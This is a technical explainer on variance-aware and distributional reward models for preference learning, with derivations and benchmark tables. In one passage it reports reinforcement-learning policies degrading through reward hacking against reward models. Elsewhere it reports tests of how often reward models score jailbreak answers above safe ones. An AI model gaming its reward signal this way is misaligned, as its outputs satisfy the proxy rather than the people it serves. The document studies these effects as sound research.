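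The penalty's success is a little surprising, because low overlap can also mean that a score is extreme. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1, a response with a mean score of 0 has an adjusted score of 0 − 8.9 = −8.9, while a much worse response with a mean score of −5 has a higher adjusted score of −5 − 0.7 = −5.7. Whether such reversals happen in practice depends on the fitted standard deviations, and a developer can check by plotting adjusted scores against mean scores.

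### Why choices don't determine the variance

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that pairwise choices cannot determine the means and variances in the Thurstone form. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c. The formula becomes

Φ((c·r(A) − c·r(B)) / √(c²s(A)² + c²s(B)²)) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

because c cancels. Every preference probability stays the same, so the loss does too. Plain Bradley-Terry avoids this problem because the formula fixes the size of the noise.

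The problem is worse when both responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, because the multiplier, like the offset, can then differ between prompts and still cancel in every comparison. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't mean that judges are less consistent on the first, unless the shared network weights happen to put both prompts on the same scale.

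Scaling matters once a method uses the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive an adjusted reward of r − s²/(2β) for a score with Gaussian epistemic uncertainty, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose a developer used a learned s in this formula with β = 1, for two responses with means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The adjusted rewards are 1.5 and 0.875, so the first response ranks higher. Tripling all four numbers fits the preference data equally well, but the adjusted rewards become 1.5 and 1.875, so the second response ranks higher.

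Even the relative sizes of the standard deviations are difficult to learn. The variances of two responses affect their comparison only through their sum, so the comparison can't show which variance is larger. Three responses to a prompt have three means and three standard deviations. Removing the arbitrary offset and scale leaves four unknowns, but there are only three pairs to compare. Four responses give six unknowns and six pairs, so developers would need at least four responses per prompt and many judgements of each pair. Comparing two responses with equal means provides no information about their variances, because the probability of preferring either one is 0.5 whatever the variances are. In a typical dataset, each response appears once, so any information about its variance has to come from other responses with similar features.

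*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports a related problem in a Gaussian reward model trained only on preferences. The fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated across responses. Rescaling them all by one common multiplier can't explain this, because it doesn't change the correlation. Multipliers that differ between prompts can change it, and so can the difficulty of learning relative variances.

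### Does PURM avoid the problem?

PURM's logistic function has a fixed scale, so multiplying the means and standard deviations by the same factor does change its probabilities. With a mean margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 0.70. Doubling both raises it to 0.78, and it approaches 0.84 as they keep growing in proportion.

The practical problem remains, though. In the normal approximation above, the logistic function acts like an additional fixed variance of 1.45 on each response, which sets a minimum for the total variance but no maximum. If all the means increase by 20%, a suitable increase in the learned variances leaves the predicted preference probabilities almost unchanged.

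A plain Bradley-Terry model has no reward variance. Multiplying all its scores by 1.2 and giving every response a standard deviation of 0.71, so that each margin has a standard deviation of 1, produces a model with substantial reward variance. The two models' preference probabilities never differ by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The difference is near its largest at an original margin of 3, where the probabilities are 95.3% and 95.9%. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 4,000 judgements at that margin, even if the margin is known exactly.

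PURM's fixed scale therefore makes the variance identifiable in principle, as long as the noise is the sum of a logistic part and a Gaussian part. In practice, random initialisation, weight decay and when training stops may affect the fitted variance as much as the preferences do. A simple check is to train PURM with several different seeds and compare the standard deviations it gives to the same responses.

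### Adding two quality thresholds

The remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* is to collect a second kind of label. Judges rate single responses as bad, normal or good, which shows whether the latent utility is above a low threshold t₁ and whether it is above a high threshold t₂. If latent utility is Gaussian, the share of judgements above each threshold is

q₁ = Φ((r − t₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − t₂)/s)

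Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then r − t₁ = s·z₁ and r − t₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r, which gives

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

For example, let the thresholds be 0 and 2.

| Response | At least normal | Good | z₁ | z₂ | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 31% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
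| B | 69% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Judges would split evenly between A and B in a direct comparison, but the ratings show that opinions about B vary twice as much as opinions about A. A single threshold would not be enough because it determines only the ratio (r − t₁)/s.

The thresholds provide the missing offset and scale. If they are too close together, the two labels are nearly redundant, and if they are too extreme, almost all responses fall on the same side. Estimating each response separately also takes many ratings. With 100 independent ratings of A, the standard error of its estimated standard deviation is about 11%, and with 10 ratings it is roughly 36%. A network needs fewer ratings per response because it shares information between similar responses. The scale is common to all prompts only if raters mean the same thing by "good" for a poem as for a medical answer.

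### How well the thresholds work

In a simulation with Gaussian utilities, where the true means and standard deviations were known, the two-threshold model recovered both. It still outperformed the unaided Gaussian model when the researchers changed 40% of the threshold labels at random.

The experiments on real data used four datasets with several votes per comparison. The votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 come from humans, and those in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models. The researchers trained each model on the share of votes for each response. The threshold labels came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the judge's scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

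| Llama size | Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | Thresholds from Skywork | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MultiPref | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| 1B | HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| 1B | HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| 1B | PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
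| 3B | MultiPref | 71.7 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| 3B | HelpSteer3 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| 8B | MultiPref | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| 8B | HelpSteer2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

Learning a variance from preferences alone doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Without thresholds, the Gaussian model beats Bradley-Terry in four of the eight rows and loses in the other four. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* says that Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley master's thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, briefly discusses the identification problem and reports that Gaussian reward models performed comparably to Bradley-Terry.

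Adding threshold labels helps in nearly every row, but this may be because they give the model extra information about quality, sometimes from a much better judge, rather than because they identify the variance. Skywork on its own scores 93.1% on RewardBench, compared with 86.1% for the larger DeepSeek model and 81.7% for the smaller one. The biggest gains came on MultiPref, the smallest dataset, where extra labels of any kind would be most useful. Some models beat the judge that supplied their labels, so they weren't simply copying it, but combining human votes with a judge's ratings could produce that result even if modeling the variance contributed nothing. The results don't include a comparison with a fixed-variance model trained on the same votes and threshold labels.

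The gains are smaller on another test of human preferences. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues assembled 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. For the 8B models, Bradley-Terry accuracy was 60.4% with either training set. Accuracy was 60.4% and 60.9% with the Gaussian model, and 60.5% to 61.8% with thresholds. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

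The researchers' threshold labels also depart from the theory. The proof assumes that a threshold label contains the same noise as a human comparison. In the experiments, an automated judge gives each response one fixed score, which the researchers then compare with the thresholds. If the network could predict that score perfectly, the threshold part of the loss would push the standard deviation towards zero, even for a response on which people strongly disagree. The fitted variance therefore partly measures how hard the judge's score is to predict. Collecting several human ratings for a sample of responses would test whether the variance also tracks human disagreement.

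The versions with thresholds also did best when used to guide a policy, in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The researchers used 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to guide a 1B policy, and graded the results with UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy's results deteriorated quickly with the Gaussian model without thresholds, as they did with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, so outputting a variance does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

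### What a Gaussian output shows about the reward distribution

A good fit from any of these models is weak evidence that the noise is Gaussian, because other shapes give almost the same preference probabilities. In PURM, a Gaussian margin with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gives a probability of 0.697. A margin that is either 0 or 2 with equal chance has the same mean and standard deviation, and it gives 0.690, even though its shape is about as far from Gaussian as a symmetric distribution can get.

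Two thresholds don't test the shape either, because some mean and standard deviation will always exactly match the two proportions they provide for each response. A third threshold makes a test possible. If latent utility is Gaussian and the third threshold is at 4, then 2.3% of judgements should rate response A above it, and 16% should rate response B above it. The ratings of A determine the third threshold's position, which isn't known in advance, and the ratings of B then test the prediction. Large, consistent errors across many responses would be evidence against the Gaussian, provided judges apply the thresholds the same way to every response.

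## Modelling rewards when groups of annotators disagree

When annotators fall into groups with different tastes, a Gaussian usually fits poorly to how much they value a response. Several reward models allow more flexible distributions, and some rank responses better than a plain Bradley-Terry model. But preference datasets rarely record which annotator made which choice, and without that information, a second peak in a fitted distribution is weak evidence for a second group of annotators.

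The distribution here is the spread of values that different annotators attach to one response, when each annotator's own opinion is stable.

### Two groups and one controversial response

Suppose 40% of annotators value response A at 4 and the other 60% value it at −1, while everyone values response B at 0. A's mean value is 1 and its standard deviation is 2.45. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation has 66% of its area above 0, so it predicts that A wins 66% of comparisons. But if annotators always pick the response they value more, A wins only 40%.

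A Gaussian can match either the win rate or the mean value, but not both. With the same standard deviation and a mean of −0.62, it gives the correct win rate of 40%, but it ranks A below B even though A's true mean is higher. The error is smaller when individual choices are noisy. If every judgement contains the usual Bradley-Terry noise, A wins 55% of the time and the Gaussian predicts 63%.

A plain Bradley-Terry model can represent this disagreement only by shrinking the margin, which is also how it represents noisy judgement. To match a win rate of 40%, it fits a margin of −0.41, although the margin is 4 for one group and −1 for the other. It would fit the same margin if everyone slightly preferred B and chose inconsistently. If the groups were equal in size, the fitted margin would be zero, as it is for two responses that everyone finds equally good.

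### Hidden context and distributional preference learning

The idea of giving reward models a distribution to account for disagreement between groups of annotators dates from 2023. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was told to apply.

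They proved that when all pairs are equally common and each response has its own free score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. In this setting, that voting rule scores a response by its average chance of beating the others, the same average win rate that appears in Munos and colleagues' analysis. Equivalently, the score is the share of responses that an annotator values less than this one, averaged over annotators. How strongly annotators feel matters only if it changes their rankings, so A would still lose to B if the first group valued A at 400 instead of 4.

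Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons cannot always determine which response has the higher mean value. In the two-group example, if the first group valued A at 1 instead of 4, A's mean would fall from 1 to −0.2, below B's, but every annotator would make the same choices as before. No training method could therefore rank A and B correctly for both populations using only those choices. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by mean value when the disagreement about each response is independent and has the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The example fails that condition because annotators disagree about A but agree about B.

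Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a distribution. One version outputs a Gaussian and uses the Thurstone formula with a learned variance. The other, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values, so the distribution can have more than one peak. In the categorical version, the probability that one response is preferred is the chance that a value drawn for it exceeds a value drawn for the other, with ties counting as half.

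The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained models on both halves without labels showing which criterion applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a model scores the harmful answer above a safe one.

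| Model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

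The models trained on both halves saw the same pairs and no extra labels, so extra information can't explain the lower jailbreak rates. The benefit came from using the low end of the distribution, since both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the plain model when ranked by their means. The categorical version's larger improvement is some evidence for a non-Gaussian shape. However, the two versions don't penalise disagreement equally, because the 1st percentile of a Gaussian is always 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, while the categorical values have a fixed minimum.

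The categorical loss depends only on which of two values is larger, so replacing the evenly spaced values with any other increasing sequence leaves it unchanged. The distance between two peaks is therefore an assumption. This is a good argument for ranking by a percentile, because changing the spacing can reorder the means but not the percentiles.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture of Gaussians is a weighted average of several Gaussian curves. Two narrow curves centred at 4 and −1, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, would describe response A almost exactly. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the ratings dataset of the same name, builds a reward model of this kind. It adds eight small output heads to a frozen reward model, and each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for a response. A router sets the heads' weights based on the prompt and any added context.

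Training has two stages. The first fits the heads to pairwise choices with equal weights. The second freezes the heads and fits the router, using a small set of preferences with context labels and a larger set without them.

The table compares the accuracy of models built on the same 3-billion-parameter base. RPR is a synthetic dataset in which every pair comes with two contexts that lead to opposite preferences. The researchers trained MiCRo, an earlier mixture model with its own router, on the same data as PRISM.

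| Method | Labels | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Pairs | 76.3% | 65.9% | 89.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | Pairs | 76.0% | 78.4% | not reported |
| MiCRo | Pairs and context | 78.3% | 82.2% | 90.2% |
| PRISM | Pairs and context | 79.1% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

PRISM beats Bradley-Terry by 17 points on RPR, but MiCRo, using the same labels, comes within about a point of PRISM on RPR and HelpSteer2. So most of the gain on these datasets doesn't depend on PRISM's particular distribution. Results from the mixture with fixed weights suggest that several heads can help without context labels, but this result isn't stable. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the same kind of mixture scored 60.6% on RPR, while a single head scored 62.2%.

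Zhou and colleagues report that the heads trained on RPR split into two sets with opposite preferences. Anonymous choices alone would not require this split. If two equally large groups of annotators have exactly opposite tastes, their margins on any pair are m and −m. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, their combined choices split evenly on every pair, as random choices would. If each RPR pair appears once with each label and the context is hidden, a model that always predicts 50% fits as well as two opposed sets of heads. The two sets may still be useful, since the router can choose between them once it has the context.

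PRISM's preference formula models groups imperfectly because it chooses a head separately for each response. Suppose one group values A at 11 and B at 10, and an equally large group values A at 1 and B at 0. Everyone prefers A. But with narrow Gaussians and equal weights, the formula gives A a win rate of only 75%, because a quarter of the time it compares the second group's value for A with the first group's value for B. The groups differ only by an offset, which the first training stage does not determine. Distributional preference learning also draws the two values independently, so it can't represent one person judging both responses either.

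The best evidence that PRISM's variances help comes from reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues trained three policies twice, once with the full mixture as the reward and once with only the router-weighted average of the means. On Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the policies trained with the full mixture scored 3.75 against 3.05, 6.55 against 6.15, and 20.2 against 19.2. The differences are small, and each score is a single figure without error bars. The two rewards also differ in more than the variances, because only the mixture reward compares each response with a baseline response.

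The numerator of the printed formula for the mixture reward is a squared difference in means, scaled by the variances, so it can never be negative. A response worse than the baseline would therefore get the same reward as one better by the same amount. The code may handle this differently, but anyone implementing the method from the paper needs to restore the sign of the difference.

### Probabilities over ratings

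*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the continuous score with a rating from 1 to 9. The language model takes a response and scoring instructions as input, and its probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to sum to 1, form the reward distribution. This requires no new output layer, and the distribution can take any shape. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B.

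Unlike the categorical model, this one counts a tie as a win for neither response, which encourages separate peaks. If judges pick A 40% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 40% chance of winning, B a 60% chance, and a tie no chance. The two distributions then can't share any rating, and at least one must have probability both above and below a rating in the other. For example, B could be certain to get a 5 while A gets a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 4 with probability 0.6. The optimum is the same whether the annotators form two groups or share one mild preference. Shared network weights may keep a trained model from reaching it, but two peaks in the model's output are not evidence of two groups.

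The paper also discusses a narrower kind of disagreement, in which two annotators prefer the same response but disagree about how much better it is. In its example, one annotator rates the pair good and normal, and the other rates it good and bad. The two groups in the example above, by contrast, disagree about which response is better.

The model was more accurate than Bradley-Terry with the same pairwise data, so the gain doesn't come from extra labels. Replacing its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. But the gain doesn't show that the fitted distributions have the right shapes, because the different loss could account for it. The final score is the mean rating, so a response with half its probability on 1 and half on 9 scores 5, the same as a response certain to get a 5.

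The researchers then added labels that mark each response as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to put its probability in the matching third of the scale. A role-play experiment with labels from human experts helps separate the effects. The table gives the average of four accuracy measures.

| Method | Role-play pairs only | With general pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5% | 66.3% |
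| Bradley-Terry, weighted by quality gap | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| Ratings | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Ratings with quality labels | 65.4% | 70.2% |

Switching from Bradley-Terry to ratings added 0.8 or 1.8 points. Using the quality labels to weight the Bradley-Terry model's pairs had almost the same effect. Adding general pairs improved every method by 2.8 to 4.8 points, more than the change of distribution did.

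On general benchmarks, where the labels came mainly from GPT-4o, adding them changed overall accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. They had a larger effect on how well the ratings reflected absolute quality, reducing the calibration error for the three quality levels from 10.6% to 5.2%.

### Energy-based rewards

An energy-based model can represent reward distributions of almost any shape. It assigns a number f(e, r) to each pair of response features e and possible reward r, and the probability of r given e is proportional to exp(f(e, r)). Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small network of this kind to a trained reward model. To score a response, their method searches for the most probable reward, usually starting from the original model's score.

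We can learn little about annotators from the flexible shape, because the network is trained on the original model's scores. For each response, the training procedure adds Gaussian noise to the original score and trains the network to distinguish the result from more widely scattered values. The original score is a fixed function of the same features the network receives, so the added noise is the only source of spread. With the published settings, this noise has a variance of about 1.2. A perfectly trained network would therefore output a Gaussian with that variance for every response, centred on the original score.

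The fitted distributions are not far from this. Across four tasks, their average variance ranges from 1.2 to 3.1 and their excess kurtosis from −0.4 to 0.9. Lochab and Zhang interpret the wide distributions for chat as a sign of ambiguous preferences. The width could also reflect how well a small network fits the scores in different regions.

The training data can reflect little human disagreement. In the main experiments, a single 7-billion-parameter reward model provides the preference labels. The method also discards the pairs whose labels contradict the original model's ranking, about 25% of the data. In the two-group example, if the original model ranks B above A, the method would discard all the judgements from the 40% who prefer A.

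The gains depend heavily on the original model. For a reward model with 44 million parameters, average accuracy rose from 42.7% to 46.0% on the RMB benchmark and from 55.1% to 56.2% on RewardBench. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 66.7% to 66.9% on RMB and from 93.1% to 93.4% on RewardBench.

Some of the gain on the small model may come from how the method treats extreme scores. When a score is outside the range −2 to 2, the search starts from a random point inside that range. The small model's scores have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so if they are roughly Gaussian, about 40% of them fall outside the range. Simply clipping the original scores would be a useful comparison.

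### Data that could reveal groups

A 40% win rate can come from very different populations. The table gives three examples, in which annotators with no preference are assumed to choose at random when they have to pick one.

| Population | A wins | Same person repeats the choice | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% always prefer A, 60% always prefer B | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.4 | 40% | 52% | 0% |
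| 80% have no preference, 20% always prefer B | 40% | 60% | 80% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that a better estimator can't recover such distinctions from anonymous two-way choices. It considers two richer kinds of data, repeated judgements by the same annotator and an option to abstain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that no method which minimises an average loss over anonymous choices can consistently estimate how much the margin varies between annotators. Most practical training methods are of this kind. Recording two choices from each person removes this obstacle.

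Two choices per person still don't show the shape of the variation. In the earlier example with Bradley-Terry noise, A wins 55% of comparisons, and the same person would pick A twice 43% of the time, compared with 31% if the two choices were independent. This shows stable disagreement, but a Gaussian spread of margins can match both the 55% and the 43%. A third choice makes a test possible, because a person would pick A all three times in 39% of cases with two groups and 36% with the matched Gaussian. Separating 39% from 36% by two standard errors takes about 1,300 annotators, even if the 55% and 43% rates are known exactly. The repeats also need to be far enough apart that people don't remember their earlier answers.

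Anonymous comparisons can reveal the groups if annotators compare A with several other responses whose values are known and are the same for every annotator. In the table, annotators are again assumed to have no noise.

| Value of the other response | A wins, two groups | A wins, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 89% |
| 0 | 40% | 66% |
| 3 | 40% | 21% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% |

The win rate stays at 40% between 0 and 3 because nobody values A in that range. However, responses that everyone values equally are difficult to find, and the comparisons can't confirm that everyone values a response equally. Asking identified annotators to rate A on a scale with several levels is more direct. A cluster of high ratings and another of low ratings would show the two groups, and asking the same people to rate other responses would show whether the groups persist.

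## Comparing two responses with uncertain scores

If its width is right, a Gaussian is usually accurate enough for choosing between two responses and estimating how often annotators would agree with the choice, but not for claiming 99.9% certainty. At ordinary levels of certainty, a wrong width causes more error than a wrong shape, and ignoring the correlation between the two scores is an easy way to get the width wrong.

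The distribution here represents epistemic uncertainty about the margin between two responses to the same prompt. It describes the range of margins that are plausible given the preference data.

### Two questions with different answers

Suppose a reward model gives responses A and B estimated scores of 2 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6, and the errors in the two estimates are Gaussian and independent. A developer might want to know whether A's true score (the score that unlimited preference data would give) is higher than B's, or whether the next annotator would prefer A.

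For the true scores, the margin is Gaussian with mean m = 2 − 1 = 1 and variance s² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so

P(A's true score is higher) = Φ(m/s) = Φ(1) = 0.84

The annotator's choice is also noisy. If the margin were known to be z, the annotator would prefer A with probability σ(z). Since the margin is uncertain, the probability of preferring A is the average of σ(z) over the Gaussian, which is 0.697 here. PURM uses the same average. Ignoring the uncertainty gives σ(1) = 0.731.

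A simple formula approximates this average well. Replace the logistic curve with a normal curve Φ(kz) that has the same slope at zero. The logistic has slope 1/4 there and the normal has slope k/√(2π), so k² = π/8. (The earlier factor of 1.702 minimises the largest gap between the curves instead of matching their slopes.) Now Φ(kz) is the chance that a standard normal variable N falls below kz. The difference N − kz is Gaussian with mean −km and variance 1 + k²s², so the average of Φ(kz) is Φ(km/√(1 + k²s²)). Converting back to the logistic gives

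P(annotator prefers A) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

In the example, the square root is 1.18, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.85, and the probability is 0.70. The approximation is less reliable for large margins. With a margin of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the exact chance that the annotator prefers B is 1.4%. The formula gives 2.3%, and ignoring the uncertainty gives 0.25%. At such margins it's better to draw a few thousand values of z and average σ(z).

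More data affects the two probabilities differently. In the earlier example about citing sources, 100 comparisons gave a margin of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The probability that the response with a source has the higher true score is above 99.99%, but the probability that the next annotator prefers it is 72%. Further comparisons would bring the first probability closer to 100% and leave the second near 72%.

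The source of the standard deviations also matters. *RewardUQ* distinguishes a model whose reward is fixed but unknown from one whose reward varies with Gaussian noise. Averaging σ(z) gives the preference probability in both cases, and a larger s moves it towards 0.5. But Φ(m/s) measures confidence in the ranking only if s is epistemic. If s comes from a network trained to output the variance of judgements, a large s means that people disagree, and the developer may still be nearly certain which mean is higher. PURM's overlap measure gives neither the preference probability nor the confidence in the ranking.

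### The correlation between the scores

The two scores come from the same weights, so their errors are usually correlated. With correlation ρ, the variance of the margin is

s² = s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ s(A) s(B)

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the margin | A's true score is higher | Annotator prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
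| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.997 | 0.73 |

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 0.48 and cuts the chance of ranking the pair wrongly from 16% to 8%. The preference probability barely changes, because the noise in a judgement has a standard deviation of 1.81 under Bradley-Terry, which is larger than any in the table. A developer therefore needs a good estimate of the correlation to say which response is better, but a rough one is enough for preference probabilities.

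The developer can avoid estimating ρ by computing the margin's spread directly, from the difference between the two responses' features for a linear head or from each member's margin for an ensemble.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

The 95% interval for the margin between two scores can exclude zero even when the scores' own 95% intervals overlap, so the common shortcut of calling overlapping scores undecided can miss a clear difference. If A's score rises to 3.2 and everything else stays the same, including the independent errors, A's interval runs from 1.63 to 4.77 and overlaps B's, which runs from −0.18 to 2.18. The margin is 2.2 with a standard deviation of 1, so its interval runs from 0.24 to 4.16 and excludes zero. The chance that A's true score is higher is 98.6%.

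The shortcut fails because it adds standard deviations where it should add variances. The intervals separate only when the margin exceeds 1.96 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 2.74, while the correct test requires a margin of 1.96. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct test requires only 1.41, about half the shortcut's threshold.

Adding the two standard deviations gives the margin's standard deviation only when the correlation is −1, so that A's score is too high exactly when B's is too low. The upper bound that Liu, Lu and Sun give for dependent answers is based on this assumption. Using their bound to test whether the margin differs from zero is therefore the same as checking whether the two intervals overlap.

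*RewardUQ* uses the overlap between the two responses' score intervals to decide which predictions count as confident. It also computes bounds on the preference probability from the highest plausible score of one response and the lowest plausible score of the other. In the original example with scores of 2 and 1, 95% intervals for each score would give bounds of 15% and 98%. The 95% interval for the margin gives narrower bounds of 28% and 95%, or 40% and 92% if the correlation is 0.5.

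The overlap rule also makes "confident" mean different things for different methods. For two independent scores with equal standard deviations, the Bayesian head's intervals of half a standard deviation separate once the higher score has a 76% chance of being truly higher. The head ensemble's intervals of two standard deviations don't separate until that chance reaches 99.8%. These settings may explain part of the difference in the methods' ranking scores.

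Turning intervals into ties loses information even when the intervals are right. Liu, Lu and Sun compared two language models, zephyr-7b-beta and dolly-v2-7b, on 805 prompts. They recorded a tie whenever the interval for the difference contained zero, and counted each tie as half a win. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, or only six more wins than losses. They present this only as an illustration of the method. If one model led by exactly one standard deviation on every prompt, every comparison would be a tie and its win rate would be 50%, although it would be expected to have the higher true score on 84% of the prompts. Averaging Φ(m/s) over prompts keeps this information.

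Their two worked examples also show that an interval around a margin doesn't cover every kind of error. In the tie, one of the two film reviews praises Will Smith for playing James Cameron, whom it also names as the film's producer. In the significant win, the winning answer gives a tequila-based recipe to someone who asked for a Bloody Mary, though the losing answer trails off into unrelated messages. The interval describes uncertainty about the weights on a fixed set of features. If those features don't capture that a review is nonsense, more comparison data will narrow the interval without making the result more sensible.

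### How much the shape matters

The table gives the chance that the response with the higher estimated score is worse, for margin distributions with the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. The Student t distribution has five degrees of freedom, which gives it heavy tails. The skewed distribution is a gamma distribution flipped left to right, with a skewness of −1, so the margin is more likely to fall far below its mean than far above it.

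| Margin, in standard deviations | Normal | Logistic | Student t | Left-skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0043 | 0.0059 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 | 0.0023 |

At a margin of one standard deviation, the ranking is correct with probability 0.84 if the uncertainty is normal and 0.86 if it is logistic. Almost no decision depends on that difference. But at three standard deviations, the expected number of wrong rankings in 100,000 comparisons is 135 for normal uncertainty, 432 for logistic and about 1,030 for left-skewed.

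By the same numbers, a developer needs a margin of 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations to be 80% sure of a ranking, and 1.6 to 1.9 to be 95% sure, across all four shapes. To be 99.9% sure, the developer needs 3.1 under the normal distribution and 3.8 to 4.6 under the other three.

At the usual thresholds, getting the standard deviation wrong is worse than getting the shape of the distribution wrong. A Laplace calculation that drops the factor p(1−p) can make the standard deviation half what it should be, so that a margin that appears to be two standard deviations is really one. Under the normal, the chance of error is then 16% instead of 2.3%. That is a sevenfold increase, while the worst shape in the table increases the chance of error by a factor of just under two.

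So the Gaussian is adequate for picking one of two responses when a choice has to be made, for flagging pairs below 80% or 95% certainty, and for predicting how often annotators will agree. Agreement predictions are especially insensitive to the distribution's shape. In the earlier example, where the margin was either 0 or 2, the preference probability differed from the Gaussian's by less than a percentage point. The Gaussian is not adequate for filtering data at 99.9% certainty, for guaranteeing that a rare and serious mistake almost never happens, or for pairs with so few comparisons that the posterior is strongly skewed.

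A developer who trusts the margin's mean and standard deviation but knows nothing about the shape of its distribution can use Cantelli's inequality. If the mean margin is k standard deviations above zero, the chance that the true margin is negative is at most 1/(1 + k²). This bound is 10% at three standard deviations, and lowering it to 1% requires nearly ten standard deviations. A distribution with only two possible values can reach the bound, so it can't be improved without some assumption about the shape.

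### Comparing without a Gaussian

The simplest alternative is to count how many ensemble members, or draws from a posterior, score A higher than B. Their share of the total estimates the chance that A's true score is higher. The average of σ(margin) across members estimates the preference probability. In the earlier ensemble, whose five margins ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, all five members score A higher and the average preference probability is 0.73.

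If all five ensemble members prefer A, this shows only that A's chance of being better is at least 55%, at 95% confidence, even if the members are independent draws from the right distribution. Twenty unanimous draws raise this bound to 86%, and raising it to 99% takes about 300. Counting draws from a Laplace approximation doesn't help either, because they are Gaussian by construction and the share above zero approaches Φ(m/s).

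To obtain draws with the bootstrap, the developer samples the training prompts with replacement, keeping all the pairs from a prompt together, then fits a new linear head and records the margin between A and B. A few hundred repetitions give a distribution of margins, which can be skewed or have several peaks. This is practical on frozen features but takes a great deal of compute for a whole language model.

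In the example with 100 comparisons about citing a source, bootstrapping the comparisons gives a standard deviation of about 0.21, close to the Laplace value of 0.22. The bootstrap fails in the example with five unanimous comparisons because every resample contains the same five votes, so every refit gives the same weight and the standard deviation is zero. The bootstrap is therefore least trustworthy for pairs that depend on features with very little data, where the Gaussian approximation is also poor.

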